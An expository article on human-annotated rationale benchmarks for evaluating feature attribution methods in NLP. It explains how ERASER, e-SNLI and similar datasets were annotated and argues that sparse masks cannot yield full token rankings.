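# Human-annotated benchmarks for feature attribution in NLP, and why sparse annotations do not yield full token rankings

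## Attribution scores and human rationales

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by dividing responsibility for it among the parts of the input. In natural language processing (NLP), the input is a text, which the model processes as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). A feature attribution method takes a trained model, a text and an output, and gives each token a score for its contribution to that output. For instance, when a classifier labels a film review positive, a method might give "superb" a high score and "the" a score near zero.

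The correct attribution scores are not known, so researchers often compare a method's scores with human annotations. Annotators read the same text and mark the words that justify the label, and a method does well if the words it scores highly are the ones they marked. Collections of texts annotated this way serve as human-annotated benchmarks for feature attribution. The comparison is difficult because annotators usually mark a few words without ranking them, while a method scores every token.

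### What a method returns

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) formally defines attribution for a network treated as a function F that maps n input numbers to a value between 0 and 1. For an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), an attribution is a list (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x), relative to a baseline, which is a neutral input that represents the absence of information. Contributions can be negative. In a medical example from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a patient's sneezing and headache count towards a prediction of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

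Attribution for text takes an extra step because a neural network represents each token as an embedding, a list of often hundreds of numbers. A method that works on the network's inputs first produces a value for each number in the list. Evaluators then combine these values, for example by adding them, into one score per token. Sorting the tokens by score gives a ranking.

Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if a token's embedding changed very slightly. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) used the absolute value of that rate of change as the token's score. In "I hate the movie", "hate" received a high score in all three of their sentiment models. But in "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the high scores from one model, a simple recurrent network, fell on the words about the plot, even though the model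 correctly classified the sentence as very negative.

A gradient can also be zero where a feature plainly matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, a function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although moving x from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradient along the whole straight line from the baseline x′ to the input:

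IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Its average is ½ and the distance is 2, so x receives a score of ½ × 2 = 1. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. For text, the baseline can be an all-zero embedding.

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the model's internals. It removes random sets of words from the text, records the model's output for each shortened text, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to texts closer to the original. The linear model's weights are the scores. LIME as first published scores only a fixed number K of words, so that a person can take in the explanation, and leaves the rest without scores.

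*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a joint payoff among players. SHAP adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages that change over every possible order. The averaging matters because "superb" may change the output a lot when it is added first but only a little when it is added after "moving". Ten words have 1,024 subsets to evaluate, and each further word doubles that number, so in practice SHAP relies on approximations.

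Attention weights differ from other attribution scores because many networks compute them anyway. They are positive numbers that sum to 1 and set how much each token's internal representation contributes to a combined one. Researchers disagree about whether they show which tokens matter to a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared them with gradients in a recurrent network and found an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none) of 0.37 on film reviews from IMDb. They could also often substitute very different attention weights without noticeably changing the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but rejected the argument from substitution, because it separates the weights from the network that learned to produce them. They argued that attention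 can provide one of several possible explanations, and that whether this is enough depends on what a person means by explanation.

Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show this with a model that multiplies two inputs, x₁ × x₂, at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of ½. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1, because only x₂ differs from the baseline. The survey also reports an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Anyone choosing a method therefore wants an outside standard, and human annotations are the most readily available one.

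### From training signal to reference

A human rationale is the set of words or sentences that a person marked as the reason for a label. The term in this sense goes back to *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007), which collected rationales to train better classifiers from fewer examples, not to judge explanations. An annotator reading film reviews also highlighted phrases that supported the label. The researchers then made copies of each review, each with one highlighted phrase deleted, and trained the classifier to be more confident about the original than about the copies. With the largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

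A year later, in *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) still used rationales for training, and they represented each one as a sequence of tags marking every word as inside or outside the highlighted text. With 1 for inside and 0 for outside, this sequence is a mask, the form in which most evaluations now use rationales.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven datasets in which people had marked supporting evidence, and proposed standard measures of how well a model's rationales match the human ones. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) extended this comparison to attribution scores. It used what is now the standard set-up, in which each token has a human "gold" label of 0 or 1 and the attribution method gives it a score on a continuous scale. Where several people annotated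 a text, the gold labels usually keep the tokens that a majority marked, though *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also tests graded labels that preserve disagreement.

Studies now often use human rationales both to train attributions and to evaluate them. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) trains a model's attention towards human masks and then scores the attention against human rationales. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trains a small network, ExpNet, to predict which tokens people would mark, and compares it with established attribution methods. On a hate speech dataset, ExpNet reached an F1 score (which combines the share of its chosen tokens that people had marked with the share of marked tokens it chose) of 0.473, against 0.396 for the best competitor. The result is more interesting because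 ExpNet had seen no rationales from that dataset. But the comparison still favors ExpNet, because it had learned from human rationales for two other tasks, while standard methods such as gradients and SHAP learn from none.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

What such a contest measures depends on the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process.

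Accurate attribution scores can be highest on words that a human rationale would leave out. For example, a classifier might label a review positive whenever the word "script" appears, because of an accident in its training data. Most readers would then accept an explanation that highlights "superb", which would be wrong about the model, and mistake the correct explanation, "script", for an error.

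In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), people judged a model's trained attention weights sensible 93.3% of the time, compared with 87.9% for a version without that training. But the weights were a poor guide to which words influenced the model's output. Checking words in order of attention took about 17 tries on average to find the most influential one, which was worse than the random baseline.

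Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgment should play no part in testing faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to do that, they would not need the explanation. Rationales marked beforehand have the same problem, since they reflect the annotators' view of what the model *should* rely on. Agreement with a human rationale therefore measures plausibility, as DeYoung and colleagues say of their own agreement scores. This stretches the definition of plausibility slightly, because a reader may find a highlighted word convincing without having marked it.

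Mihaila nonetheless considers plausibility the more principled standard when the stakes are high. The usual tests of faithfulness delete words and measure how the output changes, but deletion can leave unnatural text unlike anything the model saw in training. The model may also compensate for a missing word by using other information. These are good reasons to distrust deletion tests, but they do not make human annotations informative about the model, and the difference between plausibility and faithfulness matters most when the stakes are high. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads an explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes it for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

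### A worked example

In this example, a classifier labels the review "A superb cast and a moving script save the film" as positive. Three annotators mark the words that justify the label, and two attribution methods score all ten tokens, counting each word as one token. (Real models often split words into pieces, so Mihaila gives every piece of a marked word the value 1.) The review, the marks and the scores are invented.

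| Token | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Majority mask | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| superb | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| cast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| and | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| moving | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| script | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| save | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
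| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| film | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

All three annotators marked "superb", two marked "moving" and one marked "save", so the majority mask contains "superb" and "moving". For simplicity, every score is positive and each method's scores add up to 1.

Method A ranks "superb" first by a wide margin, then "save", then "moving". Method B ranks "moving" first, with "superb" only 0.01 behind, and then "film", which nobody marked. Lower down, A ranks "script" above "cast", and B reverses them.

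Neither method gives two tokens the same score, so each ranks all ten tokens. The majority mask marks only two, and no annotator marked more than three. The difference is larger in longer texts. In the film reviews that Atanasova and colleagues used, the average text had about 835 tokens, of which people had marked about 56, whereas a method ranks all of them. In the invented review, nobody recorded whether "superb" did more than "moving" to make it positive, which is the first point on which the two methods disagree. Nobody compared "script" with "cast" either.

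## Choosing a dataset: what annotators were asked to mark

The meaning of an unmarked word depends on the annotators' instructions. If they had to mark every reason for the label, an unmarked word is one they judged irrelevant. If they could stop after a few good reasons, it may be a word they never considered. Datasets also differ in whether annotators marked words or whole sentences, whether particular labels had special rules, and who the annotators were. Dataset builders often made these choices for purposes other than testing attribution methods.

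### Enough evidence or all of it

A rationale is sufficient if it contains enough evidence to justify the label, and comprehensive if it contains all the evidence. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a survey of 65 datasets of human explanations, illustrates the difference with a negative film review. The reviewer calls the film "extraordinarily horrendous" and then refuses to "waste any more words on it". The first phrase alone is a sufficient rationale. A comprehensive one must also include the second, because someone who saw only the second phrase could still tell that the review was negative.

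Wiegreffe and Marasović found that typical instructions encourage short and sufficient rationales and do not ask for comprehensive ones. The exact instructions are often hard to recover because most dataset papers only paraphrase them, reporting, for instance, that annotators marked words that support, indicate or determine the label, or words that are essential, useful or relevant to it. A person could reasonably mark more words as relevant than as essential.

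The guidelines for Movie Reviews, a dataset that Zaidan and colleagues made to train classifiers, are public. Annotators had to highlight the "most important words and phrases" that would tell someone to see the film, or not to see it if the review was negative. They had to mark enough to give convincing support, but the instructions included "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything." They could also skim sections such as plot summaries, even if that meant missing a rationale, so a zero in the mask may belong to a sentence that the annotator barely read.

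These guidelines left annotators to decide how much to mark. Two paid students used the same guidelines and annotation tool, but one marked an average of 5.0 phrases per review and the other 10.1. Of the phrases the more thorough student marked, 81% overlapped with a phrase from at least one of three other annotators, though a single shared word counted as an overlap. The other student had apparently left out a good deal of evidence that other people recognized. The main dataset does not show this variation because one of the researchers marked all 1,800 of its reviews alone.

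DeYoung and colleagues considered these rationales incomplete when they assembled ERASER, so they paid two fluent English speakers to mark all the evidence in the 200 test reviews. Their statistics for validation data (texts set aside for tuning models) give an idea of how much this added. The marks covered 7.45% of the tokens in 150 reviews with the original kind of annotation and 19.10% in 50 other reviews with exhaustive annotation. The exhaustively annotated reviews had more marked passages (about 11.8 per review, compared with 7.6), and the passages were longer (12.8 tokens on average, compared with 6.6).

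Taken at face value, these figures mean that the original annotators missed about three fifths of the relevant tokens. The reviews and the annotators also differed, so the instructions may not explain the whole increase. But the share of tokens marked also roughly tripled, from 1.38% to 4.47%, in Evidence Inference, a dataset of medical trial reports.

### ERASER's seven datasets

The table below describes the datasets in ERASER, using figures from DeYoung and colleagues. The lengths of marked passages come from the training data.

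| Dataset | Task | Tokens per text | Tokens per marked passage | Comprehensive rationales? | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Decide what effect a medical trial reported | 4,761 | 39.3 | New annotation of a subset | Not measured |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 110.2 | New annotation of 199 test texts | 0.618 |
| Movie Reviews | Classify a review as positive or negative | 774 | 7.7 | New annotation of the test set | 0.712 |
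| FEVER | Check a claim against a source text | 327 | 31.3 | More or less, by default | 0.854 |
| MultiRC | Judge an answer to a question about a passage | 303 | 21.5 | More or less, by default | 0.728 |
| CoS-E | Answer a multiple-choice commonsense question | 28 | 7.4 | More or less, by default | 0.619 |
| e-SNLI | Decide how two sentences relate | 16 | 1.8 | More or less, by default | 0.743 |

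DeYoung and colleagues regard the rationales in all seven datasets as sufficient. In three of the datasets the rationales were not also comprehensive, so they paid for comprehensive annotation of those. Annotating the longer texts was slow. Four medical professionals marked 125 trial reports, averaging 31 minutes per report. Crowd workers took 21 minutes per BoolQ text, much longer than expected by DeYoung and colleagues, who acknowledge that the hourly pay was unintentionally low. A film review took about five minutes.

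The expense probably explains why the new annotations cover only test sets and some validation data. The training data for these three datasets still has the original, incomplete marks. Anyone who trains a model to imitate the training rationales and then evaluates it against the new test rationales is using two different definitions of a rationale.

For the other four datasets, "by default" is a judgment about how people made them, and other researchers judge differently. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, do not expect FEVER's rationales to be comprehensive, because each is a single continuous passage that may not cover everything relevant. They agree with DeYoung and colleagues about e-SNLI, but e-SNLI's original instructions give reasons to doubt that judgment, as explained below. MultiRC is less contentious because its rationales are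 the two to four sentences that a reader needs to answer the question.

The last column of the table measures how well people agreed. Cohen's κ compares two masks token by token and corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of tokens on which the masks agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each person had marked as many tokens as they actually did, but at random. Correcting for chance agreement is essential when annotations are sparse. Two people who each mark one token in ten at random will agree on 82% of tokens, nearly all of them unmarked, but their κ will be about zero.

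DeYoung and colleagues describe the agreement as substantial or better in every dataset they measured. However, for Movie Reviews, BoolQ and e-SNLI they compared each annotator with the majority vote, which raises the measured agreement because the majority includes that annotator's own vote. In the invented review from the previous section, the three annotators' κ averages 0.78 with the majority mask but only 0.59 with one another.

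Movie Reviews had only two annotators, so a majority presumably required both. That would explain why each annotator had marked 98.9% of the tokens in the majority mask, which is nearly true by definition. Only 69.3% of the tokens an annotator marked were in the majority mask, so roughly three in ten were marked by one person alone, even though both were told to mark everything.

The figures for FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E come from a different comparison, in which members of the research team marked a sample and compared their marks with the existing rationales. The highest value in the table, 0.854 for FEVER, is based on 24 documents. FEVER texts also average only about 12 sentences, and agreeing on a sentence is easier than agreeing on individual words.

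### Words, sentences and density

When people mark whole sentences, every word in the sentence gets a 1 in the mask, including "the" and "of". If an attribution method put nearly all of its score on the one date that refutes a FEVER claim, it would match only one of about thirty marked tokens, even though the annotator may have chosen the sentence because of that date. BoolQ's marked passages are longer, averaging 110 tokens. Datasets like these can test whether a method gives high scores to the right passage, but not whether it ranks the words within that passage correctly.

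In some datasets, the annotations were never meant as explanations. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that the sentence annotations in MultiRC were collected to check that each question required reasoning over more than one sentence. Nobody marked rationales in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of short excerpts from film reviews. Crowd workers rated the sentiment of each phrase in an excerpt, and researchers later derived rationales from the ratings.

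Carton and colleagues did this with a program that works down from the whole excerpt and selects a phrase if its sentiment is stronger than that of every smaller phrase inside it. The resulting mask is comprehensive by design because it includes all the strongly positive or negative phrases. It also loses information, because the original ratings ran from −2 to 2 and the mask contains only 0s and 1s.

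Carton and colleagues compared the density of six datasets, meaning the share of tokens that are marked. They counted tokens by splitting the text at spaces.

| Dataset | Unit marked | Tokens per text | Marked tokens per text | Average share marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | Words | 774.3 | 82.4 | 11.3% |
| MultiRC | Sentences | 321.7 | 69.8 | 22.9% |
| FEVER | Sentences | 320.7 | 53.6 | 24.0% |
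| WikiAttack | Words | 51.8 | 6.5 | 19.1% |
| e-SNLI | Words | 21.3 | 5.0 | 25.2% |
| SST | Words | 19.3 | 6.5 | 34.6% |

The last column averages the share over individual texts, so it does not exactly equal the fourth column divided by the third. Such counts also depend on how a study prepares its data. For example, ERASER stores the two sentences of an e-SNLI pair as separate documents, which may be why its average for that dataset is 16 tokens rather than 21.

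An evaluator has to learn from the instructions whether unmarked tokens are irrelevant, since the share of text that is marked does not show whether an annotation is complete. Exhaustive marks in Evidence Inference cover less than 5% of the text, because a long trial report has only a few passages about any one outcome. The FEVER marks are fairly dense because they cover whole sentences, but they may leave out other sentences that are relevant to the claim.

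### Rules for particular labels

Each item in e-SNLI pairs a premise sentence with a hypothesis sentence. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. Camburu et al. (2018) gave crowd workers each pair and its label. The workers highlighted the words they considered essential, then wrote an explanation using those words. The instructions were to focus on the non-obvious parts and skip anything the hypothesis simply repeats from the premise.

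Which sentence they could mark depended on the label:

- For entailment, they had to highlight at least one word in the premise. Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), adds that words in the hypothesis were encouraged but optional.
- For contradiction, they had to highlight at least one word in each sentence.
- For neutral pairs, they had to highlight at least one word in the hypothesis and could not highlight anything in the premise.

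Camburu and colleagues introduced the last rule to stop workers from confusing the two sentences, and all the rules helped them filter out bad explanations. These aims are sensible for collecting written explanations, but the rule for neutral pairs distorts the marks. In one of their examples, the premise describes a woman standing behind a child in a swing, and the hypothesis describes a mother playing with her daughter. The written explanation is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." The worker could mark "daughter" and "mother" in the hypothesis but not "child" and "woman" in the premise, even though the explanation mentions all four words. An attribution method that gives "woman" in the premise a high score therefore matches the worker's explanation but not the mask.

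The rule also makes sufficient rationales practically impossible for the neutral label, because whether a pair is neutral depends on both sentences and the marked words come only from the hypothesis. Wiegreffe and Marasović use a neutral pair as their example of an insufficient rationale. The premise is about a shirtless man in white shorts, and the only marked words are those in the hypothesis about a man running on the sidewalk.

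e-SNLI's rationales are also unlikely to be comprehensive. Carton and colleagues expect them to be, reasoning that the texts are short and annotators were told to mark all relevant tokens. But the instructions Camburu and colleagues describe were weaker. For neutral and contradictory pairs, they encouraged workers to state every relevant element but accepted an explanation with just one. When they graded 1,000 explanations by hand, the error rate for entailment was 19.55%, partly because workers had an incentive to be brief and often gave only one of several required arguments. These errors were in the written explanations, but workers composed those from the words they had highlighted, so the highlights probably have similar gaps. *A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) rates e-SNLI as neither sufficient nor comprehensive, which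 fits the original instructions better than Carton and colleagues' expectation does.

Labels that apply because something is missing are a harder case. WikiAttack contains 1,049 Wikipedia comments in which annotators highlighted personal attacks. Comments without an attack contain nothing to highlight, so their masks are empty or nearly empty. Carton and colleagues report that the marks cover 35% of the tokens in comments with an attack and less than 5% in the others, so the dataset's average of 19.1% is not representative of either group. The difference is smaller in e-SNLI, where the marks cover close to 40% of the tokens for entailment pairs and 16% for neutral pairs.

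An attribution method scores every token even when the classifier labels a comment harmless. Carton and colleagues discuss the comment "makes sense . have a good one". Its mask is correctly empty because it contains no personal attacks. But a reader might well see "have a good one" as a sign of good will, which the instructions gave annotators no way to mark. The mask therefore gives no reason to prefer a method that ranks "good" first over one that ranks "makes" first.

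One solution is to drop such labels. FEVER had a third label for claims that the sources neither support nor refute, and DeYoung and colleagues removed it when preparing the data for ERASER. If such a label has to stay, as with harmless comments, researchers should at least report agreement with the masks separately for each label, because an average over all texts mixes two very different kinds of reference.

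### Who did the marking, and how the request was worded

Few dataset papers describe both the annotators and their instructions. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, checked the documentation for ERASER's seven datasets and found that none of it covered both. For the three sets of new annotations, they found details of the workers' qualifications and pay but no detailed instructions. For the other four, they found instructions but nothing about qualifications or pay.

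To find out whether the missing details matter, Chiang and Lee had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk annotate 100 texts from CoS-E and 100 from SST-2, a version of the film-review excerpts with positive and negative labels. They chose texts whose label was correct and easy to see. Three workers annotated each text. The workers saw the correct answer, judged whether each word was important, and had to mark at least one word as important.

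The first experiment compared workers by approval rate, the percentage of a worker's past tasks that clients had accepted. Among workers with a rate above 80%, about 17% of the CoS-E annotations had no marks, despite a clear warning that Chiang and Lee would reject these. Among workers with a rate above 95%, about 1.7% had no marks. But at every level, some workers marked only the first word of each text, or picked words apparently at random. Even some workers with the platform's "Master" qualification consistently did poor work. Chiang and Lee eventually chose workers by hand based on ten trial tasks.

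They then varied the instructions given to these better workers. Four versions asked for "words" or "parts" of the text that either "support" the label or are "critical for predicting" it. A fifth defined a word as important if removing it would make the annotator less confident of the label. The last two asked for supporting parts and included sample annotations, one with a few key words marked and the other with whole phrases marked.

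The table gives their results for the film reviews. The last two columns show how well two attribution methods agreed with the annotations, measured by average κ. Stop words are very common words such as "the" and "is".

| Instruction | Share of words marked | Stop words among the marked words | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support the label | 36% | 21% | 0.42 | 0.39 |
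| Words critical for predicting it | 29% | 17% | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Parts that support the label | 32% | 24% | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Parts critical for predicting it | 38% | 27% | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Words whose removal lowers confidence | 21% | 10% | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Supporting parts, with key-word samples | 36% | 24% | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Supporting parts, with whole-phrase samples | 45% | 28% | 0.41 | 0.34 |

For the same texts and labels, annotators marked more than twice as large a share of words under the loosest instruction as under the strictest. The precise instruction also produced the best agreement among annotators on the film reviews, while sample annotations did not improve agreement. The effects of the vaguer wordings are harder to interpret. When Chiang and Lee asked for words, "critical" led annotators to mark fewer words than "support" in film reviews, but more in CoS-E questions (43% against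 32%). Most of their findings about agreement on the reviews also did not hold for CoS-E.

The instruction also affected which method looked better. Integrated Gradients scored 0.05 higher than the plain gradient when annotators considered the effect of removing words, and 0.07 lower when they had seen samples with whole phrases marked. These results come from 100 sentences and a single model, without error estimates, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 mean little. A looser instruction also both changed the reference and lengthened the list of words taken from each method, because Chiang and Lee took as many top-scoring words as the annotators had marked on average. Still, scores for Integrated Gradients ranged from 0.34 to 0.47 across instructions, a spread about as wide as the typical gap between the plain gradient and LIME.

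The number of annotators per text varies as much as the instructions do. e-SNLI has one annotation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair, while the hate speech dataset HateXplain has three for every text. With only one annotation, researchers cannot tell whether most people would have marked the same words.

### Several rationales for one text

A single mask merges independent reasons for a label. In the invented review, either "superb" or "moving" would be enough to justify the positive label. The majority mask marks both words, just as it would if a reader needed the two together.

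Wang and colleagues at Baidu built a benchmark that marks such reasons separately. It covers sentiment analysis, deciding whether two sentences mean the same, and reading comprehension, each in English and Chinese, with about 2,000 original texts for each task and language. The annotators, who were language students, first marked all the tokens that support the label. They then sorted these tokens into sets that each had to be sufficient on its own and compact, meaning that removing any token would change the label or make it hard to determine. Together, the sets make up a comprehensive rationale.

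Three experienced annotators then rated each rationale. Its average scores had to reach 3.0 out of 3 for sufficiency, 3.6 out of 4 for compactness and 2.6 out of 3 for comprehensiveness. A rationale therefore went back for revision if even one annotator scored it below 3 for sufficiency. Wang and colleagues discarded texts that still failed after three rounds.

The sets matter mainly for sentiment. English reviews have 2.1 sets on average and Chinese ones 1.4, while the other two tasks have 1.0 in both languages. One English review, which praises a film's dialogue, music and spunk, has three sets. When Wang and colleagues score an attribution method, they compare its top tokens with whichever set matches best. A method that finds one complete reason and nothing else gets full credit, which is fair if one reason is enough to justify the label. However, a method gets no extra credit for finding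 all the reasons the annotators marked.

Wang and colleagues also tested the English sentiment rationales on a language model, RoBERTa-base. Its accuracy was 93.8% on the full texts and 92.4% on the marked tokens alone, which supports the claim that the rationales are sufficient. With the marked tokens removed, its accuracy was still 70.6%, which is well above chance if positive and negative reviews are about equally common. Either the annotators missed some evidence, or the model can use cues that people would not regard as reasons.

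### Evidence annotations for generated answers

Researchers now also apply attribution to answers that a language model generates from documents provided with the question. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores each token in the documents by how much it contributes to a particular answer token. The method adapts the Shapley value. A token gets credit if it helps predict the answer token through a nearest-neighbor search for similar contexts in the documents.

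Xiao and colleagues tested the method on Natural Questions, an existing dataset that pairs questions with Wikipedia pages on which people have labeled the answer. They treat the labeled text as the true source of the model's answer. For each of 1,000 questions, they added up the token scores within each sentence and took the five highest-scoring sentences. On average, 34.4% of the chosen sentences were in the labeled text, and the method found 52.8% of the labeled sentences. The best version of ContextCite, a rival method that scores whole sentences, performed almost the same, at 33.9% and 52.3%.

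The labels show where a person can find the answer, which need not be where the model found it. The same fact may appear elsewhere on the page, or the model may have learned it in training and hardly used the page. In these cases, a method that traces the answer to its real source would score lower. The labels are also much coarser than the method's scores. Xiao and colleagues emphasize that their method works on single tokens, but the test on Natural Questions uses only the totals for sentences.

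In two other datasets in the same study, QuoteSum and Verifiability-Granular, people marked key words in the answer and linked each to a passage, so the annotations come closer to single tokens. With the language model Llama-3, TokenShapley picked the right passage for 92.5% of 1,319 QuoteSum examples and 82.2% of 197 Verifiability-Granular examples. For each key word, the annotations still identify only the passage, so any order of the tokens within it would count as equally correct.

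Xiao and colleagues also included a test that needs no annotators. The document is a long list of randomly generated keys and values, and the model has to return the value for one key. Because the value is random, it can hardly have come from anywhere but the list, so the correct source is known. TokenShapley found it in all 500 cases, but Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a simple text search would too.

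## Why a few marked tokens do not give a full ranking

A mask can at most sort a text's tokens into two groups, with the marked tokens ranked above the unmarked ones. It gives no order within either group, so most pairs of tokens have no reference order to check an attribution method against.

### How many pairs a mask orders

A text of n tokens has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of tokens. If annotators marked m tokens, the mask orders only the m(n − m) pairs that contain one marked and one unmarked token. In the invented review, the majority mask ranks "superb" and "moving" above the eight unmarked tokens, which orders 2 × 8 = 16 of the 45 pairs. The other 29 pairs are ties, one between the two marked tokens and 28 among the unmarked ones.

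Many full rankings fit the same mask. If m of n tokens are marked, the marked tokens can fill the top m places in m! orders (m! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to m), and the rest can follow in (n − m)! orders. For the review, which has two marked tokens out of ten, 2! × 8! = 80,640 rankings fit equally well. That is about 2% of the 3.6 million possible rankings, but two of these rankings can still disagree on all 29 pairs that the mask leaves tied.

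The table applies the same count to texts of average length in four datasets, using rounded averages from Carton and colleagues.

| Text | Tokens | Marked | All pairs | Ordered pairs | Share ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented review | 10 | 2 | 45 | 16 | 36% |
| e-SNLI | 21 | 5 | 210 | 80 | 38% |
| MultiRC | 322 | 70 | 51,681 | 17,640 | 34% |
| FEVER | 321 | 54 | 51,360 | 14,418 | 28% |
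| Movie Reviews | 774 | 82 | 299,151 | 56,744 | 19% |

For the typical film review, the number of rankings that fit the mask has 1,790 digits.

If an annotator marks a fraction d of the tokens in a long text, the share of token pairs that are ordered is about 2d(1 − d), which never rises much above one half. An annotator who marked half of a long review would still leave about half of the pairs unordered, so asking people to mark more words cannot produce a full ranking.

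The shares of ordered pairs for MultiRC and FEVER also make the annotations look more useful for ranking tokens than they are. The marks in both datasets cover whole sentences, so many of these pairs rank a word like "the" in a marked sentence above a name or a date in an unmarked one.

Ties matter most when an evaluator has to choose between methods. Methods A and B order 8 of the 45 pairs in the invented review differently, and the mask can settle only one of these disagreements. Method A ranks "save" above "moving", Method B does the opposite, and the mask supports B. The methods also disagree about "superb" and "moving", but both tokens are marked, so they are tied in the mask. The other six disagreements are among "save", "script", "cast" and "film", which are also tied in the mask and which the two methods rank in exactly opposite orders.

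### What an unmarked token can mean

The counts above assume that a token marked 0 is less important than a token marked 1. That assumption is doubtful when an annotation is incomplete, meaning it leaves out relevant tokens. Incompleteness is a separate problem from sparsity, which leaves tokens tied even when the annotator is careful. Marking every relevant token can fix incompleteness, but tokens with the same label remain tied.

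Annotator 3 marked only "superb". Taken at face value, this mask orders 9 pairs, with "superb" above everything else. But the annotator might have left the other nine tokens unmarked for different reasons:

- The token is irrelevant. This is a sensible reading for "the", and it justifies putting "superb" above it.
- The token is redundant. The annotator may have noticed "moving" and skipped it because "superb" had already settled the label. The mark then shows which word the annotator picked first, which need not be the more important one.
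- The annotator overlooked the token. In that case the annotator never compared it with "superb", and the mask contains no information about the pair.

If the relevance of unmarked tokens is unknown, Annotator 3's mask does not order any pair of tokens. The same is true of any mask, sparse or dense, so m(n − m) is an upper limit on the number of pairs a mask can order.

Carton and colleagues give examples of incomplete annotations. One FEVER claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator's rationale leaves out the album's title, so a reader cannot tell which album the date belongs to. When the researchers gave their model only the marked text, its confidence in the label fell almost to zero. In a WikiAttack comment with two personal attacks, the annotator marked only one. Deleting the marked attack hardly changed the model's output, because the other was still there.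 An attribution method that gave its highest score to the unmarked attack would be counted as wrong against the annotation, even though it had correctly identified an attack.

Annotators marked 7.45% of tokens in Movie Reviews under the original instructions and 19.10% when asked to annotate exhaustively. If the two groups of reviews contain the same share of relevant tokens, a rough estimate is that 13% of the tokens left unmarked under the original instructions are relevant. A mask made under those instructions would then, in roughly one in eight of the pairs it orders, rank one relevant token above another only because the annotator stopped early.

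### Reasons that do not fit in a mask

Even if the annotator had considered every token, a mask would omit some information about why a text has its label. A mask merges independent reasons for the label, so a method that finds only one of them can score poorly. Suppose a method ranks "superb" first and "moving" last in the invented review, because the classifier needed only one of the two words. The method has found a complete reason, but it gets only 8 of the 16 ordered pairs right, no better than a random order would on average.

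In the opposite case, words matter only together. Carton and colleagues quote an e-SNLI pair in which a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying down" in the hypothesis. The annotator marked "sits" and "laying". Neither word contradicts anything alone, so it makes little sense to ask which matters more, but a full ranking would still have to place one above the other.

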